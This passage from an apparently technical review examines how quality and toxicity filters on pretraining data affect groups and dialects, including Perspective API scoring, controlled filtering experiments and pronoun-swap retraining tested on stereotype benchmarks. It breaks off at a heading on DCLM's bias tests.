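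This is mildly reassuring, but the test was not very sensitive. The models started from the same checkpoint, already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens, and the filters applied only to a further 63 billion, less than 1% of the total. The results for single countries may also be based on very few questions. The French scores of 64.3% and 57.1%, for example, equal 9/14 and 8/14, so the difference could be a single answer.

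### From retention rates to shares of a corpus

A retention rate is the percentage of a group's pages that a filter keeps. To see how it affects the group's share of the corpus, take an invented example. A group writes 2% of a million pages. A filter keeps 5% of the group's pages and 10% of everyone else's. The group goes from 20,000 pages to 1,000, and everyone else goes from 980,000 to 98,000, so the group's share falls from 2% to about 1%. In general, if the share before filtering is $p$ and the retention rates are $r_g$ for the group and $r_o$ for others, the share afterwards is

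$$p' = \frac{p\,r_g}{p\,r_g + (1-p)\,r_o}$$

For a small group, this is roughly $p$ times the ratio $r_g/r_o$. A second filter with the same rates would halve the share again, to about 0.5%. Lucy and colleagues tested their filters one at a time, so their results don't measure this cumulative effect.

The formula also shows why a ratio of removal rates can overstate how much a filter changes the balance between regions. CLD2's removal rates differed by a factor of 2.4, but the cutoff removed only about 5% of all pages. If a filter removes 4% of one region's pages and 9.6% of another's, it keeps 96% and 90.4%, so the second region shrinks by only about 6% relative to the first. The imbalance before quality filtering can be much larger. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) reports that the amount of text on cultural topics in FineWeb and its multilingual successor differs between regions by a factor of more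 than 100.

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) call it "exclusion amplification" when a filter removes more from groups that were already under-represented. They audited a filter that uses CLIP, an OpenAI model, to score how well captions match their images. Among images with a single detected face, software labelled 42.1% more as male than as female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, although the retention rates for the two groups differed by only 3.8 percentage points. The pattern did not hold for race, since images classed as white were the majority but the filter kept them less often than images classed as Black or Latino.

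### Sampling by score instead of keeping the top

A strict cutoff is not the only way to use a quality score. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two texts was better on each of four criteria: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and required expertise. They trained a smaller model to turn these comparisons into a rating $s_i$ for each document, and then drew documents at random, without replacement, with probability

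$$p(d_i) \propto \exp(s_i / \tau)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the rating affects selection. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the method keeps only the highest-rated texts, and as $\tau$ grows, the selection approaches a uniform random sample.

With $\tau = 2$, Wettig and colleagues sampled a tenth of the AboutMe pages. Under the required-expertise criterion, the sample included 22% of the pages by postdoctoral fellows and 6% of those by people who called themselves "mommy". Regional differences were small, with retention rates between 8% and 13% across all four criteria. When the team instead kept the top 10% by the same ratings, the gaps were much larger for topics, roles and regions.

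A cutoff can turn a moderate difference in average ratings into a large difference in retention, while sampling with the same biased ratings has a smaller effect. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a small group's average is half a standard deviation below everyone else's. A top-10% cutoff would keep about 3.7% of the group's pages, because few of them lie above the threshold. Sampling 10% of all pages with $\tau = 2$ would keep nearly 8% of the group's pages, because their average weight is $e^{-0.25}$, or 0.78, times that of other pages.

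Sampling lets in more pages with low ratings, but this did not make the models worse in Wettig and colleagues' experiments with 1.3 billion parameters. When they selected pages for educational value, sampling and the strict cutoff gave the same average accuracy on ten tasks, 46.7%, and sampling gave lower perplexity on general text.

### African American Language

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on African American Language, which Dodge and colleagues call African American English. They took texts from RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered web corpus, and sorted them with a dialect classifier. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave texts in African American Language lower average scores than texts in White Mainstream English, and so were more likely to remove them. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference,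 which would be surprising if the filters simply gave formal prose higher scores.

The team compared average scores, not retention rates, so this count does not show how much text each filter would remove. The texts labelled African American Language were also about a third shorter, and Lucy and colleagues found that nearly all classifier-based filters gave longer pages higher scores.

The dialect classifier, which was also used to calculate the C4 removal rates, is a more serious problem. Three native speakers of African American Language checked a sample of the C4 texts it had labelled as that dialect. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts with a classifier probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The filter test used only texts with a probability of at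 least 0.8. If RedPajama-v2 resembles C4, most of the supposed African American Language in that test had no recognisable features of the dialect, and some of the text that the filters scored lower was keyword spam.

Deas and colleagues also ran the filters on texts from known sources, and 11 of the 16 filters gave transcripts of natural conversation higher scores than both tweets and hip hop lyrics. Such transcripts are rare on the web, so developers who want a model to learn everyday African American Language may need better sources as well as less strict filters.

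Annotators judged that a native speaker was unlikely to have written 51% of the texts with dialect features that remained in C4. Most of these did not seem to be written by a human, and others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. About 12% of the documents that the classifier had assigned to the dialect shared long word sequences with hip hop lyrics. The annotators also considered 28.9% of the texts inappropriate for a model to generate and 24.5% stereotyping, but they agreed only slightly on the first question and no more than by chance on the second. Both rates were higher in the version of C4 without the blocklist. Relaxing the filter would therefore have added more text in the dialect, but a larger proportion would have misrepresented the people who speak it.

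### The writer or the kind of page?

All of these audits infer who wrote a text from indirect signs, and labelling errors can make a retention rate too high or too low. In the invented example, suppose only 30% of the pages labelled as the group's are theirs. If the rest are ordinary pages by other people, of which the filter keeps 10%, the measured rate is $0.3 \times 5\% + 0.7 \times 10\% = 8.5\%$, and the audit understates the gap. If the rest are keyword lists, of which the filter keeps 1%, the measured rate is 2.2%, and the audit overstates the gap. "About" pages are better evidence than a dialect classifier because people describe themselves there, but audits that use them miss authors who leave such details out.

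Even with perfect labels, a gap in retention rates may come from the kind of page rather than the writer. Suppose the filter in the example keeps 14% of articles and 2% of shop listings, no matter who wrote them. If articles make up a quarter of the group's pages and two thirds of other people's, and the rest are shop listings, the filter keeps 5% of the group's pages and 10% of other people's. The group's share of the articles is still the same before and after filtering.

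There is good evidence that the type of page strongly affects what quality classifiers keep. In Lucy and colleagues' regressions, many topics had stronger effects on quality scores than region did. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts pages into 24 topics and 24 formats and finds that quality filters change the proportions of both. Training on a better mix of topics and formats, without a quality filter, gave about the same overall benchmark results as filtering with the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

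The wording of a page affects its score even when the content stays the same, so page type can't be the whole explanation. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale of 0 to 5, and scores rose in all 26 subject areas they examined. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and 7% of the pages went from a score of 2 or lower to one that would pass a threshold of 3. Automatic rewriting can also make a muddled page clearer, so some of the increase may be deserved. A similar experiment could test for dialect bias directly by having native speakers write each text in both African American Language and White Mainstream English, then comparing a filter's scores for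 the two versions.

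## Models trained on toxicity-filtered and quality-filtered text

Dodge and colleagues predicted that C4's blocklist would make models worse at handling text from and about minorities, but they trained no models to test this. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, 2021) compared models trained on C4 and on three filtered versions of it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, 2023) pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 and the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that includes books, code and scientific papers. The models in both studies are tiny and old by current standards and had no post-training, but both experiments are controlled comparisons.

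Both teams used the Perspective API to select training text and then to grade the models' output, so their results depend heavily on how the API scores text.

### How the instruments score text

Perspective is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Its classifier learned from online comments that human annotators had labelled.

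Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, interpret the score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of texts of which half were toxic. If a share $\pi$ of a corpus is toxic, a score $s$ that is accurate on such a balanced set corresponds to a probability of

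$$P(\text{toxic} \mid s) = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

If 1% of the text is toxic, a passage that scores 0.9 has only about an 8% probability of being toxic. Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective processed only the first 501 characters of its input. If that limit applied to these filters, they scored most web pages on their opening paragraphs alone.

RealToxicityPrompts measures how readily a model produces toxic text. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText, 25,000 from each quarter of the Perspective toxicity scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. A model generates 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective scores them. Researchers usually report the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. If every continuation had the same chance $p$ of reaching 0.5, this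 share would be $1-(1-p)^{25}$, so a result of 44% would correspond to about 2.3% of continuations. Gehman and colleagues also compared Perspective with their own judgements and found 88% agreement on web documents but 80% on text written by GPT-2.

ToxiGen tests whether a model can recognise toxicity, especially subtle or implicit toxicity towards minority groups. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each model on ToxiGen's training examples and tested it on new ones. They did the same with two other datasets, Social Bias Frames and DynaHate. The score, which is calculated without Perspective, is the probability that the model rates a random toxic example as more toxic than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.

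### Removing toxic documents

Longpre and colleagues started with two corpora, the Pile and a deduplicated version of C4 made without the blocklist step. They removed documents whose Perspective toxicity score was above a threshold, which ranged from 0.95 (mild) to 0.3 (strict). An inverse filter instead removed the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06. The table gives percentage changes relative to a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. "Output" averages the changes on RealToxicityPrompts and on a set of prompts about gender, race and religion. "Recognition" averages the changes on the three recognition datasets, with two rounds of DynaHate counted separately, and "QA" covers about 30 question-answering datasets.

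| Filter | C4 kept | Output | Recognition | QA | Pile kept | Output | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse, 0.06 | 92.2% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 | – | – | – |
| 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 | 99.1% | −1.9 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 | 97.4% | −9.2 | −0.9 |
| 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 | 90.8% | −18.1 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 | 80.7% | −26.7 | −1.6 |
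| 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 | 60.1% | −31.1 | −2.7 |
| Blocklist | 78.6% | −25.6 | −1.8 | – | 70.7% | −28.0 | −1.6 |

Stricter filtering makes models generate less toxic text but also makes them worse at recognizing it, probably because they were trained on fewer examples. The strictest filter on C4 halves toxic output and lowers recognition by only about 5%. Most of that loss comes from DynaHate, whose examples are designed to fool classifiers. The score on DynaHate's hardest round falls from 84.2 to 75.6, while the ToxiGen score falls only from 91.1 to 90.2.

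Longpre and colleagues trained one model per corpus, so any single small difference could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the whole pattern, because recognition falls at every step towards stricter filtering on both corpora.

On C4, the Shutterstock blocklist removes nearly as much text as the Perspective filter at the 0.5 threshold and weakens the model's ability to recognize toxicity by the same amount, but it reduces toxic output less. On the Pile, the blocklist's results are close to those of the Perspective filter at 0.5, but it removes about 50% more text. The comparison may favor the Perspective filter, because Perspective is also used to score the output.

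The drop in question-answering performance is harder to interpret. Every model trained for the same number of steps, about 185 billion tokens, so models with stricter filters trained on the same text more often. On C4, the strictest threshold led to roughly one and a half passes over the text, which should do little harm by the usual four-pass rule. But Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the drop may simply reflect having less text.

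A good control for toxicity filtering would remove the same amount of harmless text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) includes this control, using a deliberately small corpus. Removing the toxic sentences, 3.4% of the total, slightly lowered performance, and removing equally many harmless sentences lowered it by the same amount, so at that scale the loss came from shrinking the corpus. Only removing the toxic sentences clearly reduced measured social bias. In the C4 experiments, the amount of text can't be the only factor, because question answering improved even though the inverse filter removed 8% of the corpus.

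### Removing low-quality documents

Longpre and colleagues filtered C4 for quality with the classifier used on the training data of PaLM, an earlier Google model. It scores text from 0 to 1, with 0 for text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. They removed documents scoring above each threshold, and for the inverse filter they removed those scoring below 0.5.

| Filter | C4 kept | Output | Recognition | QA |
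|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse, 0.5 | 73.3% | +9.7 | −0.9 | −3.1 |
| 0.975 | 90.6% | +7.3 | −0.1 | +2.5 |
| 0.95 | 83.9% | +10.4 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| 0.9 | 73.3% | +11.1 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| 0.7 | 45.6% | +9.6 | +1.8 | +0.7 |

According to the paper's main text, quality filtering improves recognition, but according to the caption above the detailed results, it makes recognition worse. The C4 results support the main text, since the mildest filter makes practically no difference and the other three improve recognition. The table has no rows for the Pile, so it can't show which claim is right for that corpus.

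The model trained on unfiltered C4 has different scores in the toxicity and quality results. On Social Bias Frames, for example, it scores 91.2 in one table and 93.1 in the other. When the quality results are recalculated with the baseline from the toxicity table, the three stricter filters still improve recognition by 1.0% to 1.6%. The increase in toxic output is less stable, shrinking from 7–11% to 3–6%.

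Quality filtering might plausibly increase toxic output because books score highly for quality but contain a lot of profanity and sex. Leaving books out of the Pile reduced toxic output by 6.2%. Stranisci and Hardmeier's audit also found that quality filters raised the proportion of sentences flagged as harmful. But the inverse filter, which removed the highest-quality text, increased toxic output too. Since removing either end of the quality scale seems to have this effect, the unfiltered model may have scored low by chance. Retraining it with other seeds would test this.

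Quality filtering improved performance most on academic and biomedical questions, even though the quality classifier gives those kinds of text low scores. Performance on questions about books fell by up to 6.7%, but that category contains only one dataset. The scores a classifier gives a type of text are apparently a poor guide to which questions a model will answer better.

### Coverage of groups and dialects

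Welbl and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing documents with Perspective toxicity scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% or 22% of the documents. They measured how well the models handled text from different groups, which Longpre and colleagues did not.

These thresholds aren't comparable with those in the later experiment. Welbl and colleagues report that only 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or higher, whereas Longpre and colleagues lost 24% of their C4 at that threshold. The figures differ partly because the C4 that Welbl and colleagues scored had already been filtered with the blocklist. Longpre and colleagues also seem to have measured the percentage of text rather than documents, which would raise their figure because toxic documents are longer. Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without announcing every change, so a developer can't safely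 copy a threshold from either study.

The strictest training-data filter reduced the share of non-toxic prompts with a toxic continuation from 44% to 17%. Filtering the output of a model trained on unfiltered data reduced it more, to 5%. The model wrote up to four continuations for each prompt, and a separate classifier picked an acceptable one.

The strictest filter also made the model worse in general, raising its loss close to that of an unfiltered model a third of its size. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Loss rose from 2.30 to 2.47 on the least toxic C4 documents and from 2.62 to 3.52 on the most toxic.

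Welbl and colleagues tested coverage by measuring how much the filters increased loss on Wikipedia sentences about different groups and on tweets in different dialects. The unfiltered model had almost the same loss on sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for female actors. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model had the lowest loss on text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering raised the loss most on that text. The unfiltered model's loss was already higher on tweets in African American English (5.53) than on tweets in White-aligned English (4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

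This is direct evidence of a harm that could only be predicted from audits. The filter's bias may not have caused all of it, because discarding 78% of C4 at random might also hurt rare dialects most. The evidence for bias is strongest for the actors, because the two sets of sentences are similar and the model handled them equally well before filtering.

Loss can also miss serious harm. Welbl and colleagues prove this for filters on a model's output. If a filter accepts every text with probability at least $\epsilon$, it can lower the probability of a document by at most that factor. Spread over $n$ tokens, the increase in loss per token is therefore at most

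$$-\frac{1}{n}\ln \epsilon$$

For a document of 100 tokens and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 0.046. A filter could therefore make a model write about female actors a hundred times less often while barely changing its loss on text about them. So although a large gap in loss is good evidence of bias, a small gap is only weak evidence of fairness.

### How a biased scorer can create or hide a gap

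Perspective has well-documented biases. Jigsaw's own early tests found that it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, and later work found that it flags African American English too often. Suppose a model writes toxic continuations 2% of the time in each of two dialects, and a scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless text in the first dialect and 4% in the second. The measured rates would be about 3% and 6%, with the difference due entirely to the scorer.

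The same bias can hide a gap between dialects if the scorer also filters the training data. The filter removes harmless text in the second dialect, so the model learns to avoid that dialect. The scorer then wrongly flags less of the model's output, and the toxicity scores improve and converge even as the model gets worse for people who speak the second dialect. Hartmann and colleagues describe this circularity as a general problem with using one tool both to filter training data and to score the model.

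To check Perspective's scores, Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate 300 continuations from each set-up. The raters also found the filtered models less toxic overall, so the improvement is not just an artefact of Perspective. But for the most strongly detoxified models, the raters judged most continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Some of this is expected, because as real toxicity becomes rarer, false positives make up a larger share of what a scorer flags. Identity terms also commonly triggered high scores. Of the continuations from the most filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

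A second comparison used prompts in African American English and White-aligned English. Perspective flagged at least one of the unfiltered model's continuations for 72% of the African American English prompts and 59% of the White-aligned ones. With the strictest filter, the figures were 22% and 14%. Human raters found little difference between the dialects. Their average toxicity ratings, in the same order, were 0.11 and 0.10 for the unfiltered model and 0.02 and 0.04 for the filtered one.

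Welbl and colleagues take this as a sign that automatic scores are limited. But the human test was too small to show that the gap was false. If all prompts carried the same risk, 72% and 59% would correspond to about 5.0% and 3.5% of single continuations. Each human average is based on 100 samples, with a standard error of 0.02 to 0.04, so the test could easily miss a difference of 1.5 percentage points.

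### Detoxifying a model after pretraining

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar harm, but they tested four interventions on an already pretrained GPT-2 medium rather than pretraining filters. One was further training on non-toxic comments. Two others, PPLM and GeDi, steer the model away from toxic words as it generates text. The last generates ten outputs and returns the least toxic.

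With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. With GeDi, as the intervention was strengthened, perplexity on African American English went from about three times that on White-aligned English to almost 400 times at the strongest setting. The larger ratio comes from pushing the method very far and is weak evidence about ordinary use. Crowdworkers also rated the detoxified models' continuations lower for prompts in African American English, particularly for staying on topic.

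The tweets in the two dialects were versions of the same messages, so differences in topic can't explain the result, which is an advantage over most audits. Xu and colleagues attribute the harm to the labelled comments used by all four methods, in which dialect features and identity terms occur disproportionately often in text marked as toxic. A pretraining filter built on such labels could pass on the same bias. Hartmann and colleagues cite the experiment to support this claim about pretraining data, but they are inferring it from a different kind of intervention.

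### The end of Perspective and newer experiments

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and offers no help with migration. Perspective scores were already difficult to compare over time. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of the API, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 models on a toxicity benchmark changed. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to repeat the original measurements, so Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

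No single tool has replaced Perspective. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) evaluated its models with Detoxify, an open classifier that anyone can keep a fixed copy of. However, Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic whatever the intent. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but the model behind it can change without users knowing, as Perspective's did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which have public weights, let users define harmful text in the prompt. This makes them more flexible, but teams using different prompts will measure different things.

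Developers have also changed how they filter. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) scores training text with a seven-billion-parameter language model and classifiers trained on labelled examples, to try to remove harmful text without losing factual knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes filtering followed by separate safety training.

Newer experiments support parts of the earlier findings but don't repeat the full comparison of filters at a larger scale. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) also finds that adding more toxic text to the training data of a one-billion-parameter model improves its recognition of toxicity on ToxiGen. *Deep Ignorance* points to two experiments in which models trained on filtered text, even after safety training, were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. Longpre and colleagues had recommended keeping toxic text in pretraining so that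 models learn to recognize it, then curbing toxic output later. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) pursues both goals during the same pretraining, by continuing to pretrain a model on toxic Reddit comments with a method meant to teach it to recognize toxic text without imitating it.

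## Stereotype scores in models retrained on altered text

Researchers use stereotype benchmarks, which are sets of short test items about social groups, to test for assumptions that toxicity scores don't measure, such as that engineers are men. In the best-controlled experiments with these benchmarks, researchers changed the pronouns in part of the training text or removed duplicates from it, rather than filtering it, and then repeated some or all of the training.

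### How answers become a bias score

WinoBias tests whether a model can identify which of two people a pronoun refers to. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) gives this example: "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The correct answer is the developer, both here and in a twin sentence that uses "he". Since most developers are men, the "he" version fits the stereotype. The bias score is the model's accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype minus its accuracy on their twins. Winogender uses similar sentences about 60 occupations.

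Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, illustrate the CrowS-Pairs test with "The Black man was aggressive" and "The White man was aggressive". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model finds the more stereotyped sentence more probable, so 50% means no overall preference. This comparison mixes two things. If $A$ is the first sentence and $B$ the second, then

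$$\log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = \log\frac{p(\text{Black} \mid \text{The})}{p(\text{White} \mid \text{The})} + \log\frac{p(\text{man was aggressive} \mid \text{The Black})}{p(\text{man was aggressive} \mid \text{The White})}$$

Only the last term relates to aggression. The term before it depends on how often each word follows "The" in the training text, and can determine the result by itself.

BBQ consists of questions with three possible answers. An item in its style might say that a grandfather and his grandson both tried to book a taxi with an app, and ask who had trouble with it. The options are the grandfather, the grandson and "can't tell", which is correct until a further sentence settles the matter. *Expert-Guided Extinction of Toxic Tokens for Debiased Generation* (2024) puts the size of the benchmark at 58,492 questions on nine characteristics, such as age and ethnicity. If a model names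 a person in $n$ answers, and $n_s$ of those fit the stereotype, the basic bias score is

$$S = 2\,\frac{n_s}{n} - 1$$

It runs from −1, when every such answer goes against the stereotype, to 1, when every one fits it.

### Swapping pronouns late in Pythia's training

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released *Pythia*, a family of models all trained on the Pile in the same order. They saved checkpoints throughout training, so researchers can resume training from one of them on altered text.

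The team retrained four models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all originally trained on the deduplicated Pile. They restarted each model's training 21 billion tokens before the end, to cover the last 7%, and replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also ran a version that covered the last 21%. Everything else stayed the same, including the order of the documents.

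After retraining on the altered text, models of every size showed less bias on both CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias. On CrowS-Pairs, the larger models started out more biased and changed the most. On WinoBias, the largest model went from favouring stereotyped answers to favouring the opposite ones as retraining progressed. Accuracy on the word-prediction test LAMBADA barely changed. The paper plots these results but does not state the size of the changes in bias.

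Biderman and colleagues used WinoBias in an unusual way that makes the result harder to interpret. They kept only the sentences that fit the stereotype and asked, for example, whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". The score is the share of stereotyped answers, with 0.5 meaning no bias. But if half the items call for "him" and half for "her", a model that always answers "her" also scores 0.5. After training on billions of tokens with hardly any masculine pronouns, a model may well choose "her" everywhere, regardless of what it has learned about librarians. This could explain much of the fall in the score, though it can't easily explain why the largest model's score fell below 0.5.

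The swap also changes the text far more than a filter does. In the audit of seven filters, the Shutterstock list lowered the ratio of Western women to Western men mentioned in the text by only about 2%. The Pythia experiment shows that altering text late in training can change a bias score, but it doesn't show that a 2% change in this ratio would have a noticeable effect.

The CrowS-Pairs scores also fluctuated during training, and Biderman and colleagues leave open whether the model's bias was changing or the test was unreliable. *PolyPythias* favours the second explanation and attributes the wide variation in bias scores to small benchmarks and poor test items. In its ten runs per model size, for models of up to 410 million parameters, a preference for male words appears suddenly between steps 100 and 1,000, when the models also learn grammatical gender.

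### Rewriting documents about particular professions

Nadkarni and colleagues made a narrower change. They looked for WinoBias pairs in which early checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, got the stereotyped sentence right and the other wrong. They then found the training documents that mentioned those professions and swapped only the pronouns that matched the stereotype, changing masculine pronouns to feminine for mostly male professions and the reverse for mostly female ones.

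The researchers retrained the one-billion-parameter model from step 5,500 to step 6,000. The swap changed 12.1% of documents for the male professions and 7.1% for the female ones, but less than 1% of tokens. They retrained the seven-billion-parameter model only from step 2,000 to step 2,150, with 7.7% of documents changed for the male professions and 4.5% for the female ones.

The accuracy gap shrank in all four experiments. Nadkarni and colleagues show the size of the effect only in a graph, and they describe both the bias and the reduction as larger in the smaller model. This is the reverse of the CrowS-Pairs pattern in Pythia, but it isn't good evidence about model size, because the larger OLMo model was retrained for fewer steps and on fewer altered documents.

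This result is better evidence about stereotypes than the Pythia result. The test gives the model a pronoun and has it predict the profession, so a general tendency to predict "her" can't produce the right answers. The swap also worked in both directions.

The choice of sentence pairs creates another problem, because the original model was right about every stereotyped sentence and wrong about every twin, which made the gap 100 points by construction. Some of those errors were probably due to chance, so almost any retraining would shrink the gap. The team therefore also retrained on the unaltered text, with three runs for each condition. Even runs with identical starting weights and data gave different results, which the team attributes to the way training is spread across many chips. In parallel experiments on factual knowledge, models retrained on unaltered text correctly answered only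 78% to 90% of the questions chosen because the original had answered them correctly. The bias experiments on the larger model used 29 and 18 sentence pairs, so each pair accounts for about 3 to 6 points.

Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that the co-occurrence of pronouns and professions is a cause of gender bias, but not the only one. They call something a cause if changing it in a controlled way measurably changes the model's behaviour. By that definition the experiment supports them, though they define co-occurrence loosely, counting a pronoun even if it refers to somebody else in the document. Their experiments on facts also suggest that models learn from more than co-occurrence. When they removed recent documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above that of always giving the most common answer. The models stopped learning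 the facts only when they removed every document that mentioned either half.

Both OLMo models were also very early in training. Later text could restore the stereotype, so it is unknown whether the effect would last until the end of training.

### How much the seed matters

Biderman and colleagues had one original run per model size. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) show how risky it can be to rely on a single run. They trained 25 copies of BERT, an older Google model that learns to fill in missing words, with different random seeds. On top of each copy they trained a small classifier to match pronouns to people, and tested it on Winogender. Their bias score is the correlation, across occupations, between the model's gender bias and the occupation's gender make-up in official US figures.

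The stereotype score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed, while accuracy stayed within a point or two of 62.6%. The team then trained every copy for another 50,000 steps on text with gendered pronouns randomly swapped, after which the scores ranged from about 0.0 to 0.4. A researcher who compared one original model at 0.1 with a retrained copy of a different model at 0.4 would have concluded that the swap made bias much worse.

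To separate the effect from chance, Sellam and colleagues compare each model with its own retrained version. If $b(s)$ is the bias of the original model with seed $s$ and $b'(s)$ its bias after retraining, the estimated effect over $n$ seeds is

$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[\,b'(s_j) - b(s_j)\,\right]$$

This estimate would have been different with other seeds or occupations. Their method, the Multi-Bootstrap, simulates repeating the experiment by resampling both. Each round draws 25 seeds at random from the 25 available, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then does the same with the 60 occupations and recalculates $\hat{\delta}$. The p-value is the share of 1,000 rounds in which the swap failed to reduce bias.

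Average bias fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001). This is convincing evidence that the drop wasn't due to the choice of seeds or test items. However, the retrained models also had 50,000 more training steps than the originals. No comparison group spent those steps on unaltered text, so some of the reduction could come from the extra training.

Sellam and colleagues also trained 25 new models on swapped text from the start. Their average bias was 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the models trained on swapped text only at the end, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.132). If the team had resampled only the seeds and treated the 60 occupations as fixed, the p-value would have been 0.005. A study with many seeds can therefore still draw a false conclusion if it has too few test items.

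### Deduplication

Pythia also allows a comparison closer to ordinary curation, because Biderman and colleagues trained every model size on the Pile both with and without near-duplicates. They trained all the models on about 300 billion tokens, which meant one and a half passes over the smaller, deduplicated corpus.

*Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?* (Belem, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) tested these models with UnStereoEval, a benchmark of sentences that should fit "he" and "she" equally well, such as "We appreciate that he's here". A model passes an item if it assigns neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. Across 28 models from several developers, pass rates in the main tests were only about 9% to 41%.

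The table shows how many percentage points deduplication added to the pass rate, so positive numbers mean less bias. ChatGPT wrote the sentences in the first three sets, with limits of 5, 10 and 20 words. The last two sets are the WinoBias and Winogender sentences without strongly gendered words.

| Parameters | 5 words | 10 words | 20 words | WinoBias | Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | +6.7 | +7.2 | +4.5 | +7.8 | +2.8 |
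| 160M | −1.4 | −2.6 | −2.0 | −1.5 | −3.7 |
| 410M | −17.1 | +0.4 | −5.8 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| 1.4B | −5.5 | −4.8 | −6.8 | −3.7 | −18.7 |
| 2.8B | +4.6 | +1.9 | +1.1 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| 6.9B | +6.5 | +0.3 | +7.9 | −3.9 | +9.4 |
| 12B | −11.7 | −8.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | +1.9 |

The results support Belem and colleagues' finding of no consistent trend. Of the 35 differences, 14 are positive and 21 negative, and the average over the seven model sizes is between −0.5 and −2.5 points on every set. Some of the Winogender differences are tiny, since that set has 107 items and 1.9 points is two sentences. The set of five-word sentences has 3,701 items, so a difference of 17 points is far too large to be explained by the choice of sentences. It could be a real effect at that model size or a difference between two training runs, but one run per corpus is not enough to tell which.

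The benchmark also has a flaw in its definition of neutral text. Belem and colleagues score each word $w$ by the difference between its pointwise mutual information with "she" and with "he", and exclude sentences that contain a word with a large score $\delta(w)$. Rearranging that definition gives

$$\frac{p(\text{she} \mid w)}{p(\text{he} \mid w)} = e^{\delta(w)}\,\frac{p(\text{she})}{p(\text{he})}$$

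When $\delta(w)$ is zero, the word doesn't change the odds, but the odds may still be uneven. If "he" is twice as common as "she" in the corpus, a model that matched these statistics would make the "he" version about twice as probable and fail the item. Male words tend to outnumber female ones in training text, as *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* reports for the corpora it examined, which may be why all the models preferred masculine pronouns on the WinoBias sentences. This imbalance can't explain why many of the same models, including the largest Pythia, preferred "she" in the sentences written by ChatGPT.

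### DCLM's bias tests

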